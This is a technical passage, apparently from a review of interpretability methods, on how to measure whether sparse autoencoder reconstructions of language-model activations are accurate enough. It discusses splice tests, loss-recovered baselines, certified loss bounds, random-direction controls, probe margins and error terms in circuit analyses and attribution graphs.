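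Another possibility is that part of the activation is dense (present on most tokens) but confined to a few dimensions. Deng, Jin and colleagues tested this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. They ran a rank-24 linear map alongside the SAE so that the map could capture the dense part and the SAE could reconstruct the rest. This removed up to 84 percent of the SAE's dense latents, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines as those active on more than a tenth of tokens.

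Deleting the dense part raised the model's loss 7.5-fold. Before the deletion, a classifier could identify the topic of an exam question from the model's activations 98.7 percent of the time; afterward, it no longer could. Ablating the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the dense part raised the loss only 2.9-fold, so the dictionary must encode the same content redundantly across many more latents.

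This is good evidence that a sparse dictionary is an inefficient way to represent part of the stream. Bypassing PC1 applies the same idea to a single dimension. However, the experiment does not show that dense content causes the floor. An SAE can reconstruct dense content by using active latents on it, as the Qwen SAEs did on tokens with massive activations. If it fails, the missing part is a fixed projection of the activation, so it would appear as linear error. Dense content may therefore account for the linear error that remains in large dictionaries, and Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank dense channel. Dense content is a less natural explanation for the nonlinear error.

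Some features may not be single directions. In earlier work, Engels and others found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, where a concept's value corresponds to a position on a circle. If a dictionary covers a circle with 8 evenly spaced latents and activates only the nearest one, it loses about 5 percent of the variance. Almost all of this loss is nonlinear error, since a linear map of the activation predicts only about a twentieth of it. With 16 latents, the loss drops to 1.3 percent. The error from two-dimensional features would therefore shrink as the dictionary grows, but covering a shape with many dimensions takes so many latents that the error could look constant.

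The error itself provides only indirect evidence for this. The length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error is not a sum of sparse features. Nobody has yet traced a large part of it to particular multidimensional features.

Finally, some of the error may come from the encoder, which can activate the wrong directions or get their strengths wrong even when the dictionary contains the right ones. Engels and colleagues kept the decoders of several SAEs and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower search for good activations that uses the same number of latents. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error barely changed. Gao and colleagues kept each token's active latents and recomputed only their strengths, which noticeably reduced the error of both ReLU and TopK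 SAEs. Better encoding therefore reduces the error but leaves most of it. Gradient pursuit is greedy and may miss the best combination of latents, so the encoder could still cause some of the remaining error.

It also leaves the decoder's directions unchanged, and they may be wrong. Engels and colleagues think the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error, by learning slightly wrong directions and strengths for features it does represent. They tested this on artificial activations by adding noise either to the input or to the reconstruction. Their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstruction and only 0.14 with the noise in the input. However, the artificial activations were themselves SAE reconstructions, and the method failed on sums of random vectors.

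*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes one way a dictionary can learn wrong directions without increasing its error. Suppose a model has a feature for animals and another for dogs, and every token about dogs has both. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs two active latents on such a token. If the SAE instead adds the animal direction to the dog latent, it needs only one and the reconstruction is just as good, so even an FVU of zero would not reveal the change. The animal latent then activates on every animal except dogs. The paper calls this feature absorption and shows that it can occur even when every feature is a single direction and only a few are active at a time.

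## Whether the model behaves the same on the reconstruction

FVU measures how far a reconstruction lies from the activation, but not how the difference affects the later layers. A small error may change the model's predictions much more than a large one. Researchers therefore also run the model on the reconstruction and check whether it still predicts the same tokens.

### The splice test

The splice test compares two runs of the model on text that the SAE has not seen in training:

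1. Run the model normally and record the loss and the next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run it again, but at one layer encode and decode the stream vector $x$ at each position, and pass the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to the next layer instead of $x$. The later layers run as usual.
3. Compare the recorded losses and probabilities.

The simplest score is the added cross-entropy, which is the spliced run's loss minus the original loss. It depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose A and B each come next half the time. If the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the spliced model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, both have an average loss of 0.71 and the added cross-entropy is zero. The KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities directly:

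$$\text{KL} = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $q_t$ is the spliced one. In this example it is 0.08.

Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which needs a third run with the activation ablated, usually by setting it to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

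A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and one no better than ablation scores 0. The score depends heavily on how much the ablation raises the loss. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the reconstruction spliced in is 3.3, which means the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by 26 percent. The table shows the resulting score for three baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
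|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | 13.0 | 97.0% |
| Equal probability for each of 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 96.2% |
| Predictions from token frequencies alone | 7.0 | 92.5% |

In this example, zero ablation gives a higher loss than guessing, because the later layers receive a vector unlike any in training and the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens. With this baseline, even a spliced loss of 4.0 would score 90 percent, although the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen by 63 percent.

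How good a reconstruction looks depends on the scale used to measure it. OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 recovers 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the spliced model's loss matches that expected of a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so this comparison magnifies small differences in loss that the zero-ablation score hides. The added cross-entropy is the safest figure to report because it needs no baseline.

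### Scores of recent dictionaries

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several types of SAE on 500 million activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each token. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested smaller dictionaries that also have to reconstruct the activation.

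| SAE type | Latents | Active per token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16,384 | 84 | 96.4% |
| ReLU | 16,384 | 1,290 | 99.5% |
| JumpReLU | 16,384 | 83 | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka | 16,384 | 80 | 98.5% |
| BatchTopK | 16,384 | 80 | 98.7% |
| BatchTopK | 65,536 | 81 | 99.0% |
| BatchTopK | 65,536 | 162 | 99.2% |

The scores use zero ablation as the baseline, so they differ less than the losses do. The sparser ReLU SAE leaves 3.6 percent of the loss unrecovered and the smaller BatchTopK SAE leaves 1.3 percent, so the ReLU SAE adds almost three times as much loss. The SAE with the best score has 1,290 active latents per token, far too many for a person to inspect.

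Scores from different models are even harder to compare, because ablation damages each model by a different amount. A ReLU SAE with about 163 active latents scores 97.7 percent in Gemma 2 2B but 91.0 percent in Pythia-160M. The added losses that Delisle and Tan measured for their standard TopK SAEs are easier to interpret, because they correspond to a fall of 8 to 11 percent in the typical probability of the correct token.

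The splice test can also rank dictionaries differently from explained variance. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for separate SAEs trained on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-4B, the attention SAEs explained much of the variance and the middle-layer MLP SAEs notably less, but splicing in the MLP reconstructions preserved the model's performance better. In Qwen3-1.7B, allowing 160 active latents instead of 80 hardly changed explained variance but generally reduced the added loss.

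### SAE errors and random errors

A model is more sensitive to errors in some directions than to errors of the same length in others. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors point in especially harmful directions. He replaced activations in the residual stream of GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a randomly chosen point at the same distance $\varepsilon$ from it as its reconstruction.

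The reconstruction changed the predictions more than the random point did at every layer, with both the KL divergence and the added loss about 2 to 4.5 times as large. Shrinkage did not explain the gap, which remained when Gurnee corrected the length of the reconstructions. He called the errors pathological and suggested that minimizing squared error might be a poor substitute for preserving what the model uses.

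However, the result depends on the choice of random errors. Gurnee's random errors are spread evenly over all 768 dimensions of the stream, including many in which real activations hardly vary. Suppose a prediction depends on one direction within a set of 50 dimensions where activations vary a lot. A random error of length 1 has an average squared component along that direction of 1/768 if it is spread over the whole stream, but 1/50 if it stays within the 50 dimensions. The second kind of error therefore moves the prediction about four times as far, even though neither kind comes from an SAE.

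Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel raised this problem in an interim report later in 2024, and Daniel Lee and Heimersheim followed it with a fuller comparison. They moved an activation towards another real activation instead of in an arbitrary direction. This is a fairer baseline for SAE errors because it follows the directions in which activations naturally vary. Compared with this baseline, SAE errors no longer had an unusually large effect on GPT-2's predictions.

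Gurnee's measurement still holds for the comparison he made. An SAE error does more damage than evenly spread noise of the same length, so adding such noise is a poor way to estimate how much a given FVU will harm performance. But the reply removes the evidence that SAE training produces specially harmful errors. The new baseline is not very reassuring, since moving an activation towards that of another text replaces some of the information about the current text with information about the other. If SAE errors have comparable effects, they change what the later layers compute. This fits the finding of Engels and colleagues that adding back either part of the error restores some of the lost performance.

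### A certificate for the reconstruction

A splice test's result strictly applies only to the texts in the test. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use the SAE to calculate an upper bound on the original model's average loss on new text from the same source. If the bound is below the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, they regard the SAE as preserving enough information to "certify" the original model.

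Such a bound requires a loss with a maximum, but ordinary cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's predicted distribution with a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. This adds at most one bit to the loss on any token and confines the loss to a range of width $\Delta \approx \log_2 V$, which is about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B.

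They run the SAE on a separate calibration text and collect every latent that becomes active into a pool. They then measure three quantities on $N$ new sequences of 32 tokens:

- the proxy risk $\hat{R}$, which is the average loss of the spliced model when the SAE may use only latents from the pool,
- the loss gap $\hat{\epsilon}$, which is the average absolute difference between the original and spliced losses with all latents available, and
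- the mismatch rate $\hat{\eta}$, which is the share of new samples that need a latent from outside the pool.

The original loss cannot exceed the spliced loss by more than the gap between them, and a missing latent can change the loss by at most $\Delta$. Adding a margin for the limited sample gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the original model's average loss $R(M)$ satisfies

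$$R(M) \le \hat{R} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\left(2\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{6}{\delta}}\right).$$

For Llama 3 8B with $N$ = 10,000 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the last term, the margin, adds about 0.75 bits. The margin goes to zero as $N$ grows, which leaves the limit in the table. Losses are in bits, and assigning equal probability to every token would give a loss of 16.97 bits. The last column is the share of positions where the original and spliced models rank the same token first.

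| Layer | Proxy risk | Loss gap | Mismatch rate | Limit of the bound | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | 1% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | 0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | 15% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 47% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 50% |
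| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 67% |

The SAEs from layer 20 onwards can pass, and the earlier ones fail no matter how much text one tests. To find out why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal passed both the original activation and its reconstruction through the next few layers and compared the resulting predictions. For layers 4 and 8, the KL divergence between the predictions grew sharply within one or two layers and eventually exceeded 11 bits. For layers 24, 28 and 30, it started small and hardly grew. The late SAEs therefore do better both because their reconstructions are more accurate and because the layers after them amplify the errors less.

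In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the bounds were close together at all six layers tested, from layer 0 to layer 10. At layer 6, splicing raised the loss only from 7.19 to 7.39 bits, and the bound for 10,000 sequences was 8.28 bits, far below the 15.62 bits that would result from giving every token equal probability.

Part of the contrast may come from the test settings. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 active latents per token for every SAE, but the Llama SAEs had been trained with 192, so the poor results in early layers are for truncated reconstructions. The number of active latents matters a lot for Llama. On a stricter version of the bound, the SAE at layer 30 needed about 5,000 sequences to pass with 64 active latents and about 1,000 with 128.

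Passing is also a weak requirement. If splicing raises the loss on nearly every sequence, the proxy risk is about the original loss plus the gap. The bound adds the gap again, so its limit is roughly

$$R(M) + 2\hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} .$$

The original loss is 5.29 bits, so an SAE with no mismatch could pass with a gap of up to (16.97 − 5.29)/2 = 5.84 bits. At that gap, the spliced model typically gives the correct token about 1/57 of its original probability, after the averaging with equal probabilities. The gap at layer 16 is smaller, and the SAE there misses the threshold by only 0.08 bits because of its mismatch rate. It might well have passed with a larger calibration text, even though the spliced model agrees with the original on the top token only 18 percent of the time.

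The SAE at layer 20 passes, but the two models agree on the top token at only 36 percent of positions. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, splicing at this layer lowers accuracy from 63 to 44 percent. A bound below equal guessing shows that the reconstruction retains some predictive information, but the model may still behave very differently.

One can also bound the original model's loss without the SAE. Measuring that loss directly on 10,000 sequences gives a bound of 5.50 bits, much tighter than the 7.92 bits obtained through the SAE at layer 30. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and see the benefit of using the SAE as separating the sources of failure. The loss gap and the agreement on the top token are more informative for judging a dictionary than whether it passes.

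### Good scores from random directions

Even a perfect score on the splice test does not show that the dictionary's parts are the ones the model uses. The later layers receive only the total $\hat{x}$, so two dictionaries that split the same reconstruction into different parts get the same score.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial activations with known parts. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and average number of active latents.

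When all the directions were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems likely in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, while the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

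Reconstruction quality is still some guide to how well the true directions are recovered. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on a more structured artificial benchmark. With 20 active latents, explained variance was 0.90 for TopK, 0.84 for JumpReLU, 0.80 for BatchTopK and 0.77 for Matryoshka. The average similarity between true and learned directions followed the same order, at 0.64, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.31. However, no particular explained variance score guaranteed that recovery was good.

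Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with controls in which some parts were frozen or constrained. The "frozen decoder" control fixes the latents' directions at random values. The "soft-frozen decoder" control lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The "frozen encoder" control fixes the weights that detect each latent at random values, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

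The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent. The editing score measures whether swapping latent activations can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
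|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatically generated descriptions correctly predicted whether a latent would activate on a text in about 88 percent of cases for soft-frozen latents and 90 percent for fully trained ones. In the splice test, the soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes did better, and the two fully frozen controls did only modestly worse than trained SAEs.

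Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with the controls 30 times on each score, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing, so their conclusion that the controls match fully trained SAEs is too strong.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 lets the soft-frozen SAE learn a great deal. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95 lowers the 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.691, but the editing score fell only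 to 0.681. The decoder's freedom to learn may therefore explain much of the control's good reconstruction, but probably not its editing score.

The frozen decoder is the cleaner test, although even its directions contain some information about the model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the overall spread of real activations. When the directions were instead drawn uniformly at random, explained variance dropped from 0.570 to 0.430, but the probing score dropped only from 0.692 to 0.669. Among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a direction the model uses, unless the SAE clearly beats such a control.

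As a different control, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal randomly reassigned latent activations to the wrong decoder directions, which substantially raised the loss gap in all three of their models. The number and size of the activations therefore can't alone account for a good splice score. But they point out that the loss gap could also rise for a dictionary with no meaningful latents, because its encoder and decoder were also trained together.

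### Similar scores, different latents

If SAEs found the model's own parts, the latents they learn should eventually stop changing with more training text. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and comparing them with SAEs trained on 500 million.

The splice score changed little with training set size. For a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and 80 active per token, loss recovered was 97.9 percent with 5 million activations, 98.5 percent with 25 or 50 million, and 98.7 percent with 500 million. The baseline is again zero ablation, so the SAE trained on 5 million activations still added about 60 percent more loss than the one trained on 500 million.

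To compare the latents themselves, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in the smaller run with one in the 500-million run to maximize the total cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were above 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

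| SAE type | Activations | Same partner in both pairings | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Two latents can be partners without representing the same thing. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both responded to comparative words such as those that come before "than".

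Other scores did not improve steadily with more data either. The choice of activations mattered as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were as far apart as possible, which favoured unusually long vectors. In 79 percent of comparisons, the resulting latents had more accurate automatic descriptions than those from random selection. But with 5 million activations, the BatchTopK SAE's loss recovered was 95.1 percent, compared with 97.9 percent after random selection. Sparsity may explain some of that drop, because this SAE had only 51 active latents per token in the evaluation, rather than 80.

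The low overlap may be due to shorter training in the smaller runs as well as to less data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations would last about 2,400 steps and 500 million about 244,000, so both statements can be true only if the smaller runs also used smaller batches.

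The overlap could also be higher than it would be between independent runs, because the two runs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the starting weights had been different. Korznikov and colleagues found that most decoder directions in one of their SAEs were still close to their starting values after 5 percent of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. Two runs with the same starting weights can therefore have similar latents partly because neither run has moved far from those weights.

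## How small an error must be for a given claim

A dictionary's reconstructions can be accurate enough for one claim but not for another, so none of these scores sets a single threshold for acceptable error. A reconstruction is accurate enough for a claim if the claim would still hold once we added the reconstruction error back.

### The margin test

Let $x$ be an activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the error. For a readout with weights $w$,

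$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e, \qquad |w \cdot e| \le \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert .$$

The error changes the readout by $w \cdot e$, whose size is at most the product of the lengths of $w$ and $e$, and reaches that maximum only if $e$ points along $w$ or directly against it. If a probe classifies a concept as present when its readout is above a threshold, and the reconstruction's readout is 2 above it, the margin is 2. The conclusion that the concept is present still holds if $w \cdot e$ is smaller than 2 in size. It also holds for a larger error if correcting that error would move the readout further above the threshold.

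Suppose an error has length 10 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the readout vector has length 1, and the margin is 2. In the worst case, the error changes the readout by 10, five times the margin. If the error pointed in a random direction, the typical change would be $10/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.36, less than a fifth of the margin. The margin is safe in the random case but not in the worst case, and we cannot tell from the error's length which case applies.

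SAE errors are poorly modeled as random, because some of the error probably comes from directions missing from the dictionary, as work by Engels and colleagues suggests. If a probe reads such a direction, $w \cdot e$ is the entire signal. Even with random errors, some changes will be large if there are many readouts. Across 50,000 unrelated readouts, one for each token in a vocabulary, the largest change would be about 1.6. Averaging over texts helps only if the sign of $w \cdot e$ varies. Averaging over 100 texts reduces random changes of 0.36 to about 0.04 but leaves a constant bias of 0.36 unchanged.

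Anyone who has computed $\hat{x}$ also has $x$, so measuring $w \cdot e$ takes only one subtraction and one dot product per token. The worst-case bound is useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which readouts people will want.

FVU is no substitute for this measurement. If $w_1, \dots, w_d$ are perpendicular readouts of length 1, then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} (w_k \cdot e)^2 = \lVert e \rVert^2 .$$

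The squared error fixes the sum of the squared changes but not how they are distributed over the readouts.

### Which part contributed most

A claim that one attention head or MLP layer contributed most to a logit needs no reconstruction. The recorded vectors add up exactly, so any lead larger than rounding error is enough. A claim about the effect of removing the component needs a larger lead, because removal can change the divisor, which the shares hold fixed. In an earlier example, a head with a share of 0.5 in a logit of 10 had a direct effect of 0.31. A second head with a share of 0.45 that leaves the divisor unchanged would have a larger direct effect, so a lead of 0.05 in share would be too small to show that removing the first head matters more.

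When a readout is split into contributions from SAE latents, the error contributes too. Suppose a readout of 5 consists of 2.0 from latent A, 1.5 from latent B, 0.3 from the bias and 1.2 from the error. Latent A contributes exactly 0.5 more than latent B. But researchers usually want to rank the concepts behind the latents. If the SAE underestimated how strongly B's concept was present, part of the 1.2 should be credited to that concept, and 0.5 would be enough to make the two concepts' contributions equal.

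A small error share would not show that the ranking is correct either, because the error could contain 1.0 from B's concept and −1.0 from something else, which cancel out. One check is to repeat the ranking with a second dictionary that makes different errors.

### Whether a concept can be read from an activation

An existing probe may fail on reconstructions even though a new probe trained on them would work. If every reconstruction is 10 percent too short, a readout of 1.05 becomes 0.945 and falls below a threshold of 1. Refitting the probe can lower the threshold to 0.9, which restores every original classification. The margin test applies to the existing probe, but for refitted probes we have to compare what the best readouts recover from the original activations and from the reconstructions.

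Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, makes this comparison with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the weights. If the rows of $X$ are $n$ activations and $y$ lists a target value for each, the best readout predicts $K_X y$, where

$$K_X = X\left(X^\top X + n\lambda I\right)^{-1} X^\top .$$

The distortion for a target is $\lVert K_X y - K_{\hat{X}} y \rVert^2$, the squared difference between the predictions from the original activations and those from the reconstructions.

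Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equally sparse codes but preserve different readouts. For example, if the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), one SAE could return (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another could return (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per activation. If we fit a readout with $\lambda = 0.5$ to a target that is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, the prediction for the first activation is 0.50 with the original vectors, 0.69 with the first SAE and 0.50 with the second. If we reverse the target, the prediction for the second activation is 0.50 with the original vectors, 0.50 with the first SAE and 0.69 with the second.

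Squared error and average readout distortion also weight directions differently. Suppose two directions have total squared activations of 100 and 1. Leaving out the first adds 100 times as much squared error as leaving out the second. With $n\lambda = 1$, it adds only about four times as much average readout distortion (0.98 compared with 0.25), because strengthening a direction that is already easy to read hardly improves the readout.

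Deshpande therefore trained SAEs with an extra loss term for readout distortion, estimated on random targets. Three such SAEs for the eighth block of GPT-2 small had 10.6 to 11.4 percent less distortion than matched SAEs trained on squared error alone, and 0.06 to 0.31 percent less reconstruction error. Each had 16,384 latents, of which about 31 were active per token.

The gain was an average over targets. The new SAEs did clearly better on 67 to 69 percent of targets, the ordinary ones did clearly better on 9 to 10 percent, and the rest showed no clear difference. Each target was a random direction in the space of values for 128 tokens, so the percentages do not apply directly to meaningful concepts. When Deshpande trained probes on only five latents in Pythia-160M, across 60 groups of concepts, the new SAE did very slightly worse. The evidence covers only one layer of one small model and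 one pair of SAEs in another. But the proof holds in general, so one has to test a particular concept before claiming that it survives compression.

A concept can also be readable without a latent representing it, because an accurate probe can rely on something that merely accompanies the concept in the test data. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) searched for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases, both among neurons and in transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988, so a text with the phrase almost always scored higher than one without it. But in the text that activated the chosen unit most strongly, the unit responded to the phrase itself for almost none of the phrases with neurons, compared with 76 percent with transcoders.

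### What an intervention will do

To predict the effect of an intervention from a reconstruction, we also need to know how the later layers respond to the error. As with a steering vector, each later layer can amplify the error or cancel part of it. If each of 30 layers added 10 percent to the current error, the final error would be $1.1^{30}$, or about 17, times the original, whereas if each removed 10 percent, about 4 percent of the original would remain.

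Patrawala and colleagues found that real layers do both, depending on the direction of the change. Growth matters only relative to the rest of the stream, because normalization cancels a change in overall length.

Attention can amplify an error in a single step. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 6 and 5, so its attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. An error that lowers the first score by 2 swaps the weights. If the tokens' transformed vectors each have length 5 and point in opposite directions, the head's output changes by 4.6. A small error can do this if it lies in a direction that the head's query or key matrix amplifies strongly.

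The margin test is still valid for interventions, but we have to apply it to the output after rerunning the later layers. If the claim is that steering will raise one token above another, the margin is the difference between their logits.

Good predictions on average don't show that a reconstruction is accurate enough to support a claim about a specific task. When Deshpande spliced the reconstructions into GPT-2, the new SAEs gave a KL divergence 1 to 3 percent lower than the ordinary ones on web text. But on prompts that ask for the right one of two names, the model's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs.

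Researchers can keep the reconstruction error out of the comparison by adding the intended change to $x$ instead of $\hat{x}$. To double a latent with activation 3 and direction $d_j$, they add $3d_j$ to the original activation. Later layers then receive the same error in both runs. The latent may still represent only part of the concept, so doubling it may not have the same effect as doubling the concept.

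### Circuits that keep the error term

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce a behaviour. Claiming that a circuit is complete requires a smaller error than the other claims do, because it implies that nothing outside the circuit matters much to the behaviour, including whatever the reconstruction leaves out.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat the SAE errors as parts of the circuit. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of each layer in Pythia-70M. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the activations' variance. Marks and colleagues then used gradients to estimate the effect of each latent and each error term, and kept those whose effect exceeded a threshold.

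One of their tasks was to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the model's average preference for one verb form over the other with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the preference of the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the preference with everything averaged. If these are 2.5, 3 and 0.5, the faithfulness is 0.8.

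A circuit of fewer than 100 parts, including error terms, was enough for most of the model's performance, whereas reaching half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair, because a single error term is a whole vector while a neuron is one number, so they repeated the test without error terms. Removing the errors of attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited the performance any circuit could reach.

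The reverse test removed the circuit and kept everything else. Removing a few parts eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error terms in place. The errors were therefore necessary for good performance but not sufficient. A residual-stream error contains everything the SAE missed, so deleting it at every layer may damage the model in ways unrelated to verbs. The result neither shows nor rules out that the errors contain a missing piece of the agreement circuit.

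### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper, use cross-layer transcoders. A latent in layer $l'$ reads the residual stream at that layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With the error included, the output of MLP layer $l$ is

$$y^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'} + e^l ,$$

where $a^{l'}$ lists the activations of the latents in layer $l'$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}$ holds their directions for layer $l$.

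For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with this sum. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization scales at their recorded values, much as Golden does for the detached Jacobian. The result is a "local replacement model", which reproduces all the original activations and logits on that prompt. The only nonlinear steps left are those that decide whether each latent is active. Before that step, the input to a latent is a sum over everything earlier:

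$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} .$$

Here $s$ runs over earlier latents, token embeddings and error terms, $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ if it is a latent and 1 otherwise, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection from $s$ to $t$. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is an edge in the "attribution graph" for the prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, explain that one backward pass from a latent gives all its incoming edges exactly.

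Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. Without the error terms, the reconstructions are much less accurate. With the largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts, all of which the original model answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

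The sum also leaves out why each head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. Reconstruction error does not measure this omission, so a graph with no reconstruction error could still omit the most important step.

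### How much influence passes through the errors

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure the role of the errors. They first take the absolute value of every edge and scale each part's incoming edges to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that comes from the token embeddings rather than from error terms. The completeness score is the average share of a part's direct input that does not come from an error, weighted by how much the part influences the output.

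Suppose every node in a graph gets 20 percent of its input from errors. The completeness score is then 0.8 regardless of path length, while the replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if paths have two steps and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ if they have four.

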